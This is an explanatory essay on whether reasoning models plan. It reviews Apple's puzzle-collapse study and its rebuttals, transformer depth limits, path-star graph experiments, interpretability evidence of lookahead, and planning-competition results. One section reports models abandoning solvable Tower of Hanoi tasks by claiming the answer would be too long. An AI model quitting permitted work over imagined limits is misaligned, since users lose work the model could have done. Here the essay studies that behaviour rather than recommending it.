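In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which reported that reasoning models solve small puzzles well but fail completely once the puzzles pass a certain size. Critics called the test unfair, and they were partly right, because some puzzles had no solution and others needed answers longer than the models could write. The researchers dropped both kinds from a revision that November. But the models had also failed on solvable puzzles with answers short enough to write out, and those failures still need explaining.

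### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles that they could enlarge one notch at a time without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed at size N | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 8 disks (127 to 255 moves) |
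| Checkers Jumping | Make N red and N blue pieces change places | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Roughly proportional to N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Interleave two stacks of blocks into one | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

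In the well-known solution to Tower of Hanoi, you move eight disks by moving the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, then the seven on top of it. The same method moves the seven, the six and so on. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't make any single move harder to choose.

Apple's Blocks World has room for only three stacks, so a model can't solve it by spreading every block on the table. A simple alternative is to take blocks alternately from the two stacks and pile them in the empty place, which already puts them in the goal order, and then move the pile twice, one block at a time, to get it to the right place. This takes 90 moves for 30 blocks.

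The main comparison tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking and DeepSeek-R1, against their ordinary counterparts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution.

### What happened as the puzzles grew

With the same amount of computation, ordinary models did better on the easiest puzzles and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero or close to it.

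As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models used more thinking tokens at first, then fewer as they approached collapse, although they were far below their token limit. The drop was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning models scale.

In the most striking test, the prompt included the solution method. Accuracy on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping hardly changed, and the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Finding the method therefore can't be the models' only problem.

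For Checkers Jumping, however, the supplied method only told the model to try each possible move and backtrack from dead ends, so the model would still have had to carry out the search itself. Pushkin and Abbé's experiment was fairer because their prompt gave the best strategy for the puzzle. Even so, o4-mini kept getting a few of the moves wrong.

A similar test of Tower of Hanoi in *A model of errors in transformers* used a more direct rule. To find which disk to move at step $n$, write $n$ in binary and find the position of the last 1. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised list of moves wouldn't work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became less accurate as the number of requested moves grew, and their accuracy fitted a formula based on small errors that build up together. In one simple case, the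 formula is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $a$ is accuracy, $c$ is the number of moves and $r$ measures the noise. Suppose a model succeeds half the time at some length. At half that length, this formula gives 94% success, and at double the length it gives 16%. Independent errors would give 71% and 25%. Noise alone can therefore produce a fall steep enough to look like a collapse, although a good fit doesn't prove that noise was the cause.

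### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known criticism, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and raised four main objections. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote most of the text. It went viral, and The Decoder reports that Alex Lawsen then described it as a joke full of errors. In a post quoted by Kellogg (2025), Lawsen wrote that what he had "intended as obvious satire" looked just like what many people try to pass off as real research. Shin (2025) had discussed the paper with a journal club as work by Anthropic researchers, and published a correction in November.

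In his corrected version, Lawsen admits two mistakes. He counted tokens per move inconsistently. He also assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which made the length limit look much tighter than it was. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the rebuttal and concluded that Apple's findings still looked basically correct. But anyone can check Lawsen's objections, whatever his intentions, and one of them exposed a serious mistake in Apple's paper.

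### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen's first objection was that solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles don't fit within the 64,000-token limit. At his corrected figure of 10 tokens per move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, while an 8-disk solution needs only about 2,600. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the collapse began well within the limit and that the first error came long before the end of the answer. They also removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

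In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came too early for the limit itself to be the cause. Lawsen argues instead that models stop because they expect the answer to be too long, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

Models do sometimes give up because the answer would be too long. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six reasoning models puzzles with up to 12 disks and looked for complaints about answer length in their chains of thought. They attributed 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's to this, but only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. These shares are rough because a language model sorted the chains of thought. It wrongly flagged about a fifth of those that human readers had cleared and missed about a fifth of the real complaints.

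Some of the complaints were also justified. Igbinedion and colleagues call the behaviour "context anxiety" and maintain that every puzzle fitted within the token limits. But by their own figures, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move in their format, so a 12-disk puzzle takes about 102,000 tokens, and they allowed only 64,000.

Giving up doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for every model. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful chains of thought that contained no complaints about length. With 7 disks, the share of attempts with such complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of problems the model solved rose only from one to two out of 30.

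Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the length explanation another way in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. It also wrote fewer tokens per request on the largest puzzles, even though each answer was short, so answer length can't fully explain the drop in effort.

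This test has its own weakness, because a model that starts mid-solution has to work out where it is in the procedure. It wouldn't need to do that if it wrote the whole solution in order. Performance got worse when two copies of the model took turns. The pair began to struggle at 4 disks, and in most trials it made only legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

### River crossings that nobody could solve

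Lawsen's strongest objection concerned River Crossing. A three-seat boat can take at most five pairs across safely, but Shojaee and colleagues used one for puzzles with six or more pairs. Those puzzles were impossible, and the researchers counted every attempt at them as a failure.

The revised version of "The Illusion of Thinking" kept only river-crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It argued that the main finding still held because the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. This is a fair defence of the finding, but the impossible puzzles had added no evidence for it.

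Lawsen added that models had lost marks for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he gave no example of a model recognising this. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview impossible Blocksworld problems in 2024, it identified only about a quarter of them as impossible.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Apple had used for puzzles of up to three pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat.

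Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs is not very impressive, because a four-seat boat allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Partners always stay together, so the safety rule never matters. A three-seat boat can't carry two pairs, so some pairs have to split up and every crossing has to be checked against the safety rule. Five pairs need only 11 crossings, but the solver has to find them without such an easy routine.

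Shojaee and colleagues suggested that models had seen few large river crossings in training, which would make the failures partly failures of retrieval. That can't easily explain why the models failed with three pairs and two seats, since this is the classic "jealous husbands" puzzle. But Apple's version replaces the couples with actors and agents, so a model that relied on familiar wording might not have recognised it.

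### Is a longer solution a harder one?

Lawsen also objected that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, whereas in other puzzles a solver has to choose among many possible moves. Shojaee and colleagues mostly agree. They report that models could complete about 100 moves of Tower of Hanoi more than half the time but failed river crossings that take about ten. They therefore compare different sizes of the same puzzle and avoid ranking different puzzles by solution length.

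A related complaint was that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than just any valid one, although the simulator accepted either. The prompt printed in the revision asks only for a sequence of moves, but a sample chain of thought for Tower of Hanoi still refers to a request for the "minimum sequence". A model that looked for the shortest solution may have done extra work that did not improve its score.

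### Writing a program in place of the moves

To support his last objection, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. However, he gives no exact scores and admits that he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

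Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning. They compared using a program to using software in an exam that tests integration by hand. They also pointed out that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data.

Their point about training data is a good one, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for teaching recursion, in which a program calls itself on a smaller version of a problem. A model could therefore reproduce the program from memory, and the same short program works for 3 disks or 15. Lawsen's result shows that the models could produce the method, which weakens any claim that they failed because they lacked one. It doesn't show that they could carry out the method or invent one for an unfamiliar puzzle.

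Lawrence Chan, of the evaluation group METR, thinks the ban on programs misses what matters in practice. According to The Decoder, he argues that a language model with a simple code interpreter can do this kind of reasoning, and that people should judge the whole system. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, he notes that larger models have overcome many of the limits earlier papers identified.

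### Would a constant error rate explain it?

The revision gives enough detail to compare the collapse with simple compounding. With 8 disks, the first error typically came near move 40 of 255. If half of all attempts went wrong by then and the error rate was constant, step accuracy would be

$$0.5^{1/40} \approx 0.983,$$

and the chance of completing all 255 moves would be about 1%. So the model wouldn't need to suffer any sudden breakdown to fail almost every time at 8 disks.

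But the same error rate doesn't fit other puzzle sizes. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve the 5-disk puzzle 58% of the time, but it was nearly perfect. The first error would also come at about the same move regardless of the number of disks, provided the solution is long enough. Instead, models sometimes got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

The models may have changed their approach as the puzzles grew. Lawsen notes in the corrected version that, with many disks, they tend to skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the list of moves. A model that does this loses much of the benefit of written reasoning, which made a large difference in the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues. This would help explain why the models think less near the collapse. It would also fit Apple's finding that, on the hardest puzzles, ordinary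 models sometimes got further than reasoning models before their first error.

Critics had also blamed the randomness in how each token is picked. Shojaee and colleagues turned it off for DeepSeek-R1, and the model still collapsed. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at 8 disks with randomness and none without it. However, their Tower of Hanoi test has only one puzzle of each size, so without randomness repeated attempts should come out almost the same, and the test amounts to little more than one attempt per size.

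The newer results from Igbinedion and colleagues decline more gradually. The table compares them with what a constant error rate would predict, using each model's score at 7 disks to set the rate:

| Disks | Moves | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Predicted | o4-mini | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 98% | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| 7 | 127 | 74% | – | 83% | – |
| 8 | 255 | 41% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
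| 10 | 1,023 | 8% | 9% | 22% | 22% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

With 30 problems at each size, some of these percentages can't be exact, so small differences mean little. The predictions are still fairly close, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 apparently failed mostly by giving up rather than by making errors in individual moves. The shape of an accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong.

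Claude Sonnet 3.7 also did much better here than in Apple's test, where Shojaee and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed completely from 8 disks up. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Apple instructed models to include a complete list of moves for every potential solution they explored while thinking, and the later prompt didn't include that instruction.

### Newer models and the remaining dispute

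*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers again report that accuracy falls sharply once puzzles pass a certain size, which differs from puzzle to puzzle. They interpret this as evidence of pattern matching because, they argue, real reasoning should get worse gradually.

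That inference doesn't hold for Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the correct method with 99.9% accuracy per move would succeed 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. The paper also warrants some caution because, in its worked example of a water-jug puzzle, it claims to have measured out 4 units when the jugs hold 2 and 5.

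Reasoning models don't collapse on every long task. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests whether models can follow chains of equivalences. On problems of size 144, GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had error rates of about 1%, while Gemini 3 Flash, tested as a model without reasoning, had an error rate of about 22%. This task doesn't involve choosing actions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro has also succeeded on large planning problems. These results suggest that the sizes at which the models Apple tested collapsed are a poor guide to the limits of the best models of 2026.

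Marcus and Chan still disagree about what the failures mean. Marcus sees neural networks' old weakness on problems unlike their training data, while Chan sees a system with limited working space sensibly looking for a shortcut. Tower of Hanoi is a poor puzzle for deciding between these views because its method is well known and requires no search. River crossings with few travelers and a small boat are more useful because their solutions are short enough to rule out length as the cause of failure, but finding them still requires comparing alternatives.

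## How much can a model plan before it writes anything?

Language models do some planning before they write, but most of the planning researchers have found reaches only a few words ahead. This is a problem when a model answers without a chain of thought. The right first action can depend on something much later in the plan, as in the three-block problem, and the model has to work out that action in the computation that produces its first word.

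The network's depth limits how much planning a model can do before it writes anything. Ordinary training may also fail to teach the model to do planning that is within this limit.

### Why a single pass allows only so many steps

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. To produce a token, the network passes the text so far through every layer once, from bottom to top. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, and each position can use the results from the layer below for earlier positions. A longer prompt therefore increases the amount of parallel computation, but a 32-layer network still has only 32 sequential steps in which to build one result on another.

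Some long tasks need very few rounds. If someone turns a coin over a thousand times, the network can count the turns all at once and check whether the total is odd. Rotating an object about different axes is harder because the order of the rotations matters. The network can still save rounds by combining neighbouring rotations in parallel. It combines rotations 1 and 2 at the same time as 3 and 4, then combines the results. Eight rotations take three rounds this way, and 128 take seven. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of rotations, while the number of layers is fixed.

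Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth circuits can simulate a single pass of a transformer whose arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. These circuits consist of connected logic gates, each of which can read any number of inputs and count them. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to answer. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that such circuits can't simulate every machine with a fixed number of states, or decide whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links. Finding such a route is the simplest form of planning, where the points are states and the links are actions.

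Writing lifts this limit because each new token goes back in as input and the network runs again from the bottom layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much that adds for an input of length $n$:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only what constant-depth circuits can do |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still not route-finding in general |
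| About *n* | Simulate any machine with a fixed number of states |
| About *n*² | Decide whether a route connects two points |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time |

The limits in this table depend on the same unproved conjectures. The abilities are proved for an idealised transformer, whose attention splits equally among the best-matching positions and whose layers rescale their inputs slightly more flexibly than usual. The proofs show only that suitable network settings exist, not that training would find them. Even the last row doesn't cover all planning problems. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so unless P equals PSPACE, which most experts think is false, some planning problems need chains of thought that grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's size.

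These results concern inputs that grow without limit, but real prompts have a limited length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) therefore examines how large an input a fixed number of layers can handle. It shows that 32 layers can be enough to find connections among 128 points, or to follow a finite-state machine for 107 steps. With 80 layers, the figures rise to 2.1 billion points and 440,000 steps.

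These results may overstate how much a model can plan, because the prompt contains the whole map. A planning problem gives only a starting state and the rules for moving, so the network would have to work out the map itself. This difference matters most when the problem is large and can't be solved by a simple method.

### What happens when researchers take the writing away

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps trained networks can complete in one pass. The network must identify which of 60 possible orientations an object has after a list of rotations. For the set of rotations they used, theory predicts that a single pass does no better than guessing once the list is long enough.

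Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced those notes, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Networks trained without notes could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even though their training had included the correct orientation after each rotation. Filler doesn't help because it gives the network more positions to work on but no extra rounds of computation. This fits Kambhampati's remark that asking a model to "pause" makes no difference.

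In another version, the networks wrote down only some of the orientations, at regular intervals, and still did no better than chance. He and colleagues treat this as more evidence that the chain has to grow with the input. But limited depth can't fully explain the failure, because a four-layer network trained differently could track about 30 rotations without writing anything down. The networks probably didn't learn to track the rotations between the orientations they wrote down.

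The same is true of full-sized models. With its chain of thought, Qwen3-32B named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight, but it never got above 3% without it. Four rotations shouldn't be too many for a network that deep, and the model did just as badly with easier sets of rotations that a single pass can in theory handle. It evidently hadn't learned to do this kind of tracking without writing out the steps.

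On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the accuracy of four reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points. On AIME24, a harder set of competition problems, it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points. These models were trained to answer after a long chain of thought, so the drop may exaggerate how badly a model trained to answer directly would do.

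He and colleagues also cut the chains short. With only the first half of its chain, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the AIME24 problems, and in 38% of them that half already stated the answer. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by no more than 4.5 points on any test, presumably because the model could still find the sentence containing the answer. So by the end, the model mostly reads off a result it reached earlier in the text. This is compatible with Kambhampati's description of chains of thought as "mumblings", because under the theory the text must carry information from one step to the next but needn't make sense to a person.

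### A graph with one real decision

Even when a problem fits easily into one pass, a model may not learn to solve it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a very simple planning task to show this. In a path-star graph, several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees the links in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write the path between them. Here is a small one:

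```
2→8   7→5   9→1   7→2   8→4   5→9
start 7, goal 4
```

The answer is 7, 2, 8, 4. Someone who starts at 7 has to choose between 2 and 5 without knowing where they lead. It is easier to start from the goal, because only 8 leads to 4, only 2 leads to 8, and 2 comes straight from 7. (A Blocksworld problem can take this form too, with arrangements of blocks as the points.)

Now suppose there are five branches and the model has five points to write. If it guesses the first point and then follows the links, it gets the first one right a fifth of the time and each of the others every time, as long as the earlier points it is given are correct. Its average accuracy per step is

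$$\frac{0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1}{5} = 0.84,$$

yet it finds the right path only 20% of the time. The compounding formula would predict $0.84^5$, or 42%, because it spreads the errors evenly over all the steps. Here they all fall on the one step that requires looking ahead. A test that averaged over single steps would make this model look fairly good at planning.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on 200,000 of these graphs. The table shows how often each found the right path on new graphs with five branches:

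| Model | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Correct earlier points hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 19.1% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large, already trained on text | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0% |

With ordinary training, all three did about as well as guessing, even though the new graphs had the same shape as the training graphs.

### How training teaches the shortcut

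During ordinary training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In the example above, the text already contains the 2 when the model predicts the next point, so the model only has to find the link that begins with 2 and copy the 8. It can do this without using the goal.

Networks learn this lookup quickly, and after that they learn nothing about planning from the later points. Only the first point still depends on the goal, and to get it right a network has to trace the whole branch back from the goal. A mistake at any step gives a wrong answer. If each of five steps could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and the training signal doesn't show when one is almost right. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do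 arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.

To check that the networks were using it, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first point. With five branches, the networks followed the chosen branch to its end at least 99.5% of the time, wherever it led.

A model that writes the path backwards avoids the hard decision. Hiding the correct earlier points removes the shortcut, but training becomes so much harder that only GPT-2 Large learned the five-branch task this way. It became accurate on the later points first, which suggests it was working back from the goal.

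The backwards version also shows why a chain of thought should help. A reasoning model can trace the path from the goal there, then write the answer in the required order.

### Training models to look further ahead

Another remedy is to train the model to predict several tokens at once. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks on graphs with two branches. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. They traced the reason in a two-layer network. On the shortest graphs, the extra token is the goal, so the first layer learns to attend to the goal, and the second layer then learns to find the link that leads into it.

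Training networks to predict several tokens did more than remove the shortcut. These networks also did better in most tests on trees that branch at every point, where following links is never enough. On a logic puzzle that involves finding true/false values to satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87% when the network predicted seven tokens at a time. Developers already use this kind of training in large models such as DeepSeek-V3.

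Predicting several tokens at once doesn't always work on bigger graphs. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five branches, and only training on the order of upcoming tokens gave perfect accuracy. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), networks that learned to predict their own next internal state solved almost every graph with up to seven branches. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a network that feeds its internal state back in for several rounds before it chooses a token. This adds depth without adding words, and it improved results on mazes and Sudoku.

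The next-latent study also shows how a lack of foresight affects arithmetic. In Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, most of the networks' calculation errors came in the last equation. A network that had used its numbers badly in the earlier equations would finish with a false one that appeared to reach the target.

Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that people have read too much into path-star graphs. Frydenlund got ordinary next-token training to work on small graphs by making any of several modest changes, such as hiding a few of the correct points, mixing branches of different lengths, or sometimes asking for a path to a point partway along. Each change gives the network easier versions of the same problem to learn from, and most leave the shortcut available, but none worked well as the graphs grew.

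Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty is about planning. In one test, the networks first had to list the starting point of every branch with its matching end point. This involves no choice between branches, yet the networks learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. They struggled to follow a branch through a shuffled list, which any planner would have to do before choosing a branch.

Neither side disputes that a transformer with a few layers can solve these graphs. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to how next-token training adjusts the network, not to the network itself. Frydenlund's results make it hard to argue that next-token training always prevents planning, especially since ordinary text contains problems of many sizes.

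### Fragments of familiar solutions

Path-star networks fail on problems just like the ones they were trained on. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied a more familiar pattern, in which models fail mainly on problems larger than those in their training. They broke tasks such as multiplying long numbers into graphs of smaller calculations. GPT-4 correctly multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers only 59% of the time. Merrill and Sabharwal cite the study's finding that GPT-4 did worse as the graphs got deeper. After further training on multiplication, GPT-3 was nearly perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed at larger ones.

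When the trained model answered correctly, the fragments of calculation it needed had usually appeared more often in its training data than when it answered incorrectly. Dziri and colleagues concluded that it was matching fragments of solutions it had seen and had not learned the whole procedure. Such matching is approximate retrieval of intermediate steps. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and common fragments may also be easier to compute.

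Later work makes the line between fragments and procedures less clear. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the networks that wrote notes could not have seen most of the $60^{128}$ possible lists of 128 rotations before. But each written step needed only the effect of one rotation on one orientation, which the networks had practised many times. A system that always picks the right fragment and applies it in the right order is following a procedure, though problems arise when the fragments don't quite fit together.

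A network can learn the streets of a city well enough to produce mostly valid routes without learning one consistent map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* repeats a test that Vafa and colleagues devised in 2024, using networks trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The ordinary next-token network always chose a legal next turn, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were valid, but only 85% were valid with frequent random detours. When two different routes led to the same corner with the same destination, the network continued in the same way only 65% of the time.

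### Looking for plans inside the network

Researchers can also look for planning directly in a model's internal activity. They train a second network to break that activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one idea, such as the word "rabbit". Then they turn a feature up or down and see how the text changes.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku by having it complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next line. Normally the second line ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended with "a powerful habit". The model had therefore settled on a likely last word in advance, and that choice influenced the words before it.

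Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, put the distance at six tokens. They gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Its features for "habit" had no effect until the last word, so this model rhymed without planning.

One strict test for planning requires a feature that points to a particular later token. Suppressing that feature early must change the next token, change something in between, and remove the later token from the text. Gemma passed this test on some programming tasks but improvised on other, similar ones, without planning ahead. In one task it passed, it had to sort pairs of items by the second item, using code that ends in `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature for the "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma eight tokens earlier. When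 that feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second item.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One test required planning one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest was reliable. Setting the features for "accountant" and similar words to zero made the models less likely to write "an" correctly. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely.

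The results were weaker for rhymes, which required looking further ahead. At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for its rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but they didn't adapt the words before it to fit. When the researchers removed the last word and asked for the new rhyme, the models were no more likely to produce it after the altered line than after the original. The largest models sometimes prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night", but planning further ahead was rare.

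Other researchers look for signs of future words without changing anything inside the model. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters guess people's heights, one after another. The models' internal activity partly predicted later guesses, but much less well for guesses further ahead. This is weaker evidence of planning because, as Hanna and Ameisen point out, you could predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 even though it has no need to plan.

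A Blocksworld action such as "unstack C from A" takes about four or five tokens, so a span of six to eight tokens would cover one or two actions. Even this estimate is generous, because a rhyme is a single target, whereas each action in a plan depends on the ones before it. However, none of these studies covers the largest models of 2026, and planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning. In ordinary training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, but when it learns from its own output, it has to continue from the wrong "a".

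### How long a task can a model do without writing its reasoning?

*Think Fast* (2026) measures this using a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about three minutes, and the time horizon for models answering this way has doubled roughly every year. METR's time horizons for agents, which can reason in writing and use tools, are far longer.

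Tasks that take a person three minutes can require very different numbers of steps. A person might spend three minutes trying to remember a fact that a model could recall in a single pass. In the same time, a person with a table of rotations to consult could probably follow an object through four rotations, but Qwen3-32B almost never managed that without writing.

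## Do current reasoning models search, or retrieve at greater length?

Language models plan only a few words ahead before they write, so a reasoning model that solves a long planning problem must work out most of the plan in its chain of thought. By 2026 the best of these models could solve large, newly generated problems even when every name in them was a random string, so they can't have been recalling whole plans. They mostly appear to follow a known procedure accurately for hundreds of steps. There is less evidence that they search among alternatives, and researchers disagree about whether the chain of thought describes what a model is computing.

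### 360 new problems

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, so that models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem, without code or other tools. The validator VAL checked every plan. The researchers then repeated the test after replacing every name with a random string.

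| Model or planner | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in this test came out only four months apart, in April and August 2025. Corrêa and colleagues think the improvement probably comes from GPT-5's training for reasoning.

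Goebel and Zips (2025) found in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking each solved 63% of 93 competition problems. The problems came from competitions held between 2000 and 2014, so Goebel and Zips couldn't tell whether the models had reasoned or had remembered published solutions. GPT-5 and the Gemini models can't have remembered solutions to the new problems, which didn't exist when the models were trained.

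### Where the best model wins and loses

The totals hide large differences between domains:

| Domain | Task | Best classical planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacked blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 21 | 25 | 18 |
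| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several vehicles | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to their places | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro owes its overall lead to two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. On the other six, it solved 156 problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 181. Across all eight domains, the study's three classical planners between them solved at least 253 different problems, more than Gemini did.

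A simple routine works well in both of Gemini's best domains. In Spanner, each spanner works only once and the agent can't walk back, so it should pick up every spanner on the way to the nuts. Many planners handle this badly because their distance estimates ignore everything that an action undoes. In the simplified problem, one spanner can be reused to tighten all the nuts, so the estimate doesn't favor collecting the others. A model that identifies the routine from the rules doesn't need to search.

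Miconic has an even simpler routine, which is to fetch each passenger and take them to the right floor. The planners solved every Miconic problem, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. The largest problems have 470 passengers and plans of well over a thousand actions, so a model could fail them by making one mistake while following the right routine. GPT-5 did produce one valid Miconic plan with 1,729 actions, however. Rovers, where Gemini did worst against the planners, also has plans of over a thousand actions, so mistakes in writing out a long plan could explain its failures there as easily as a lack of search.

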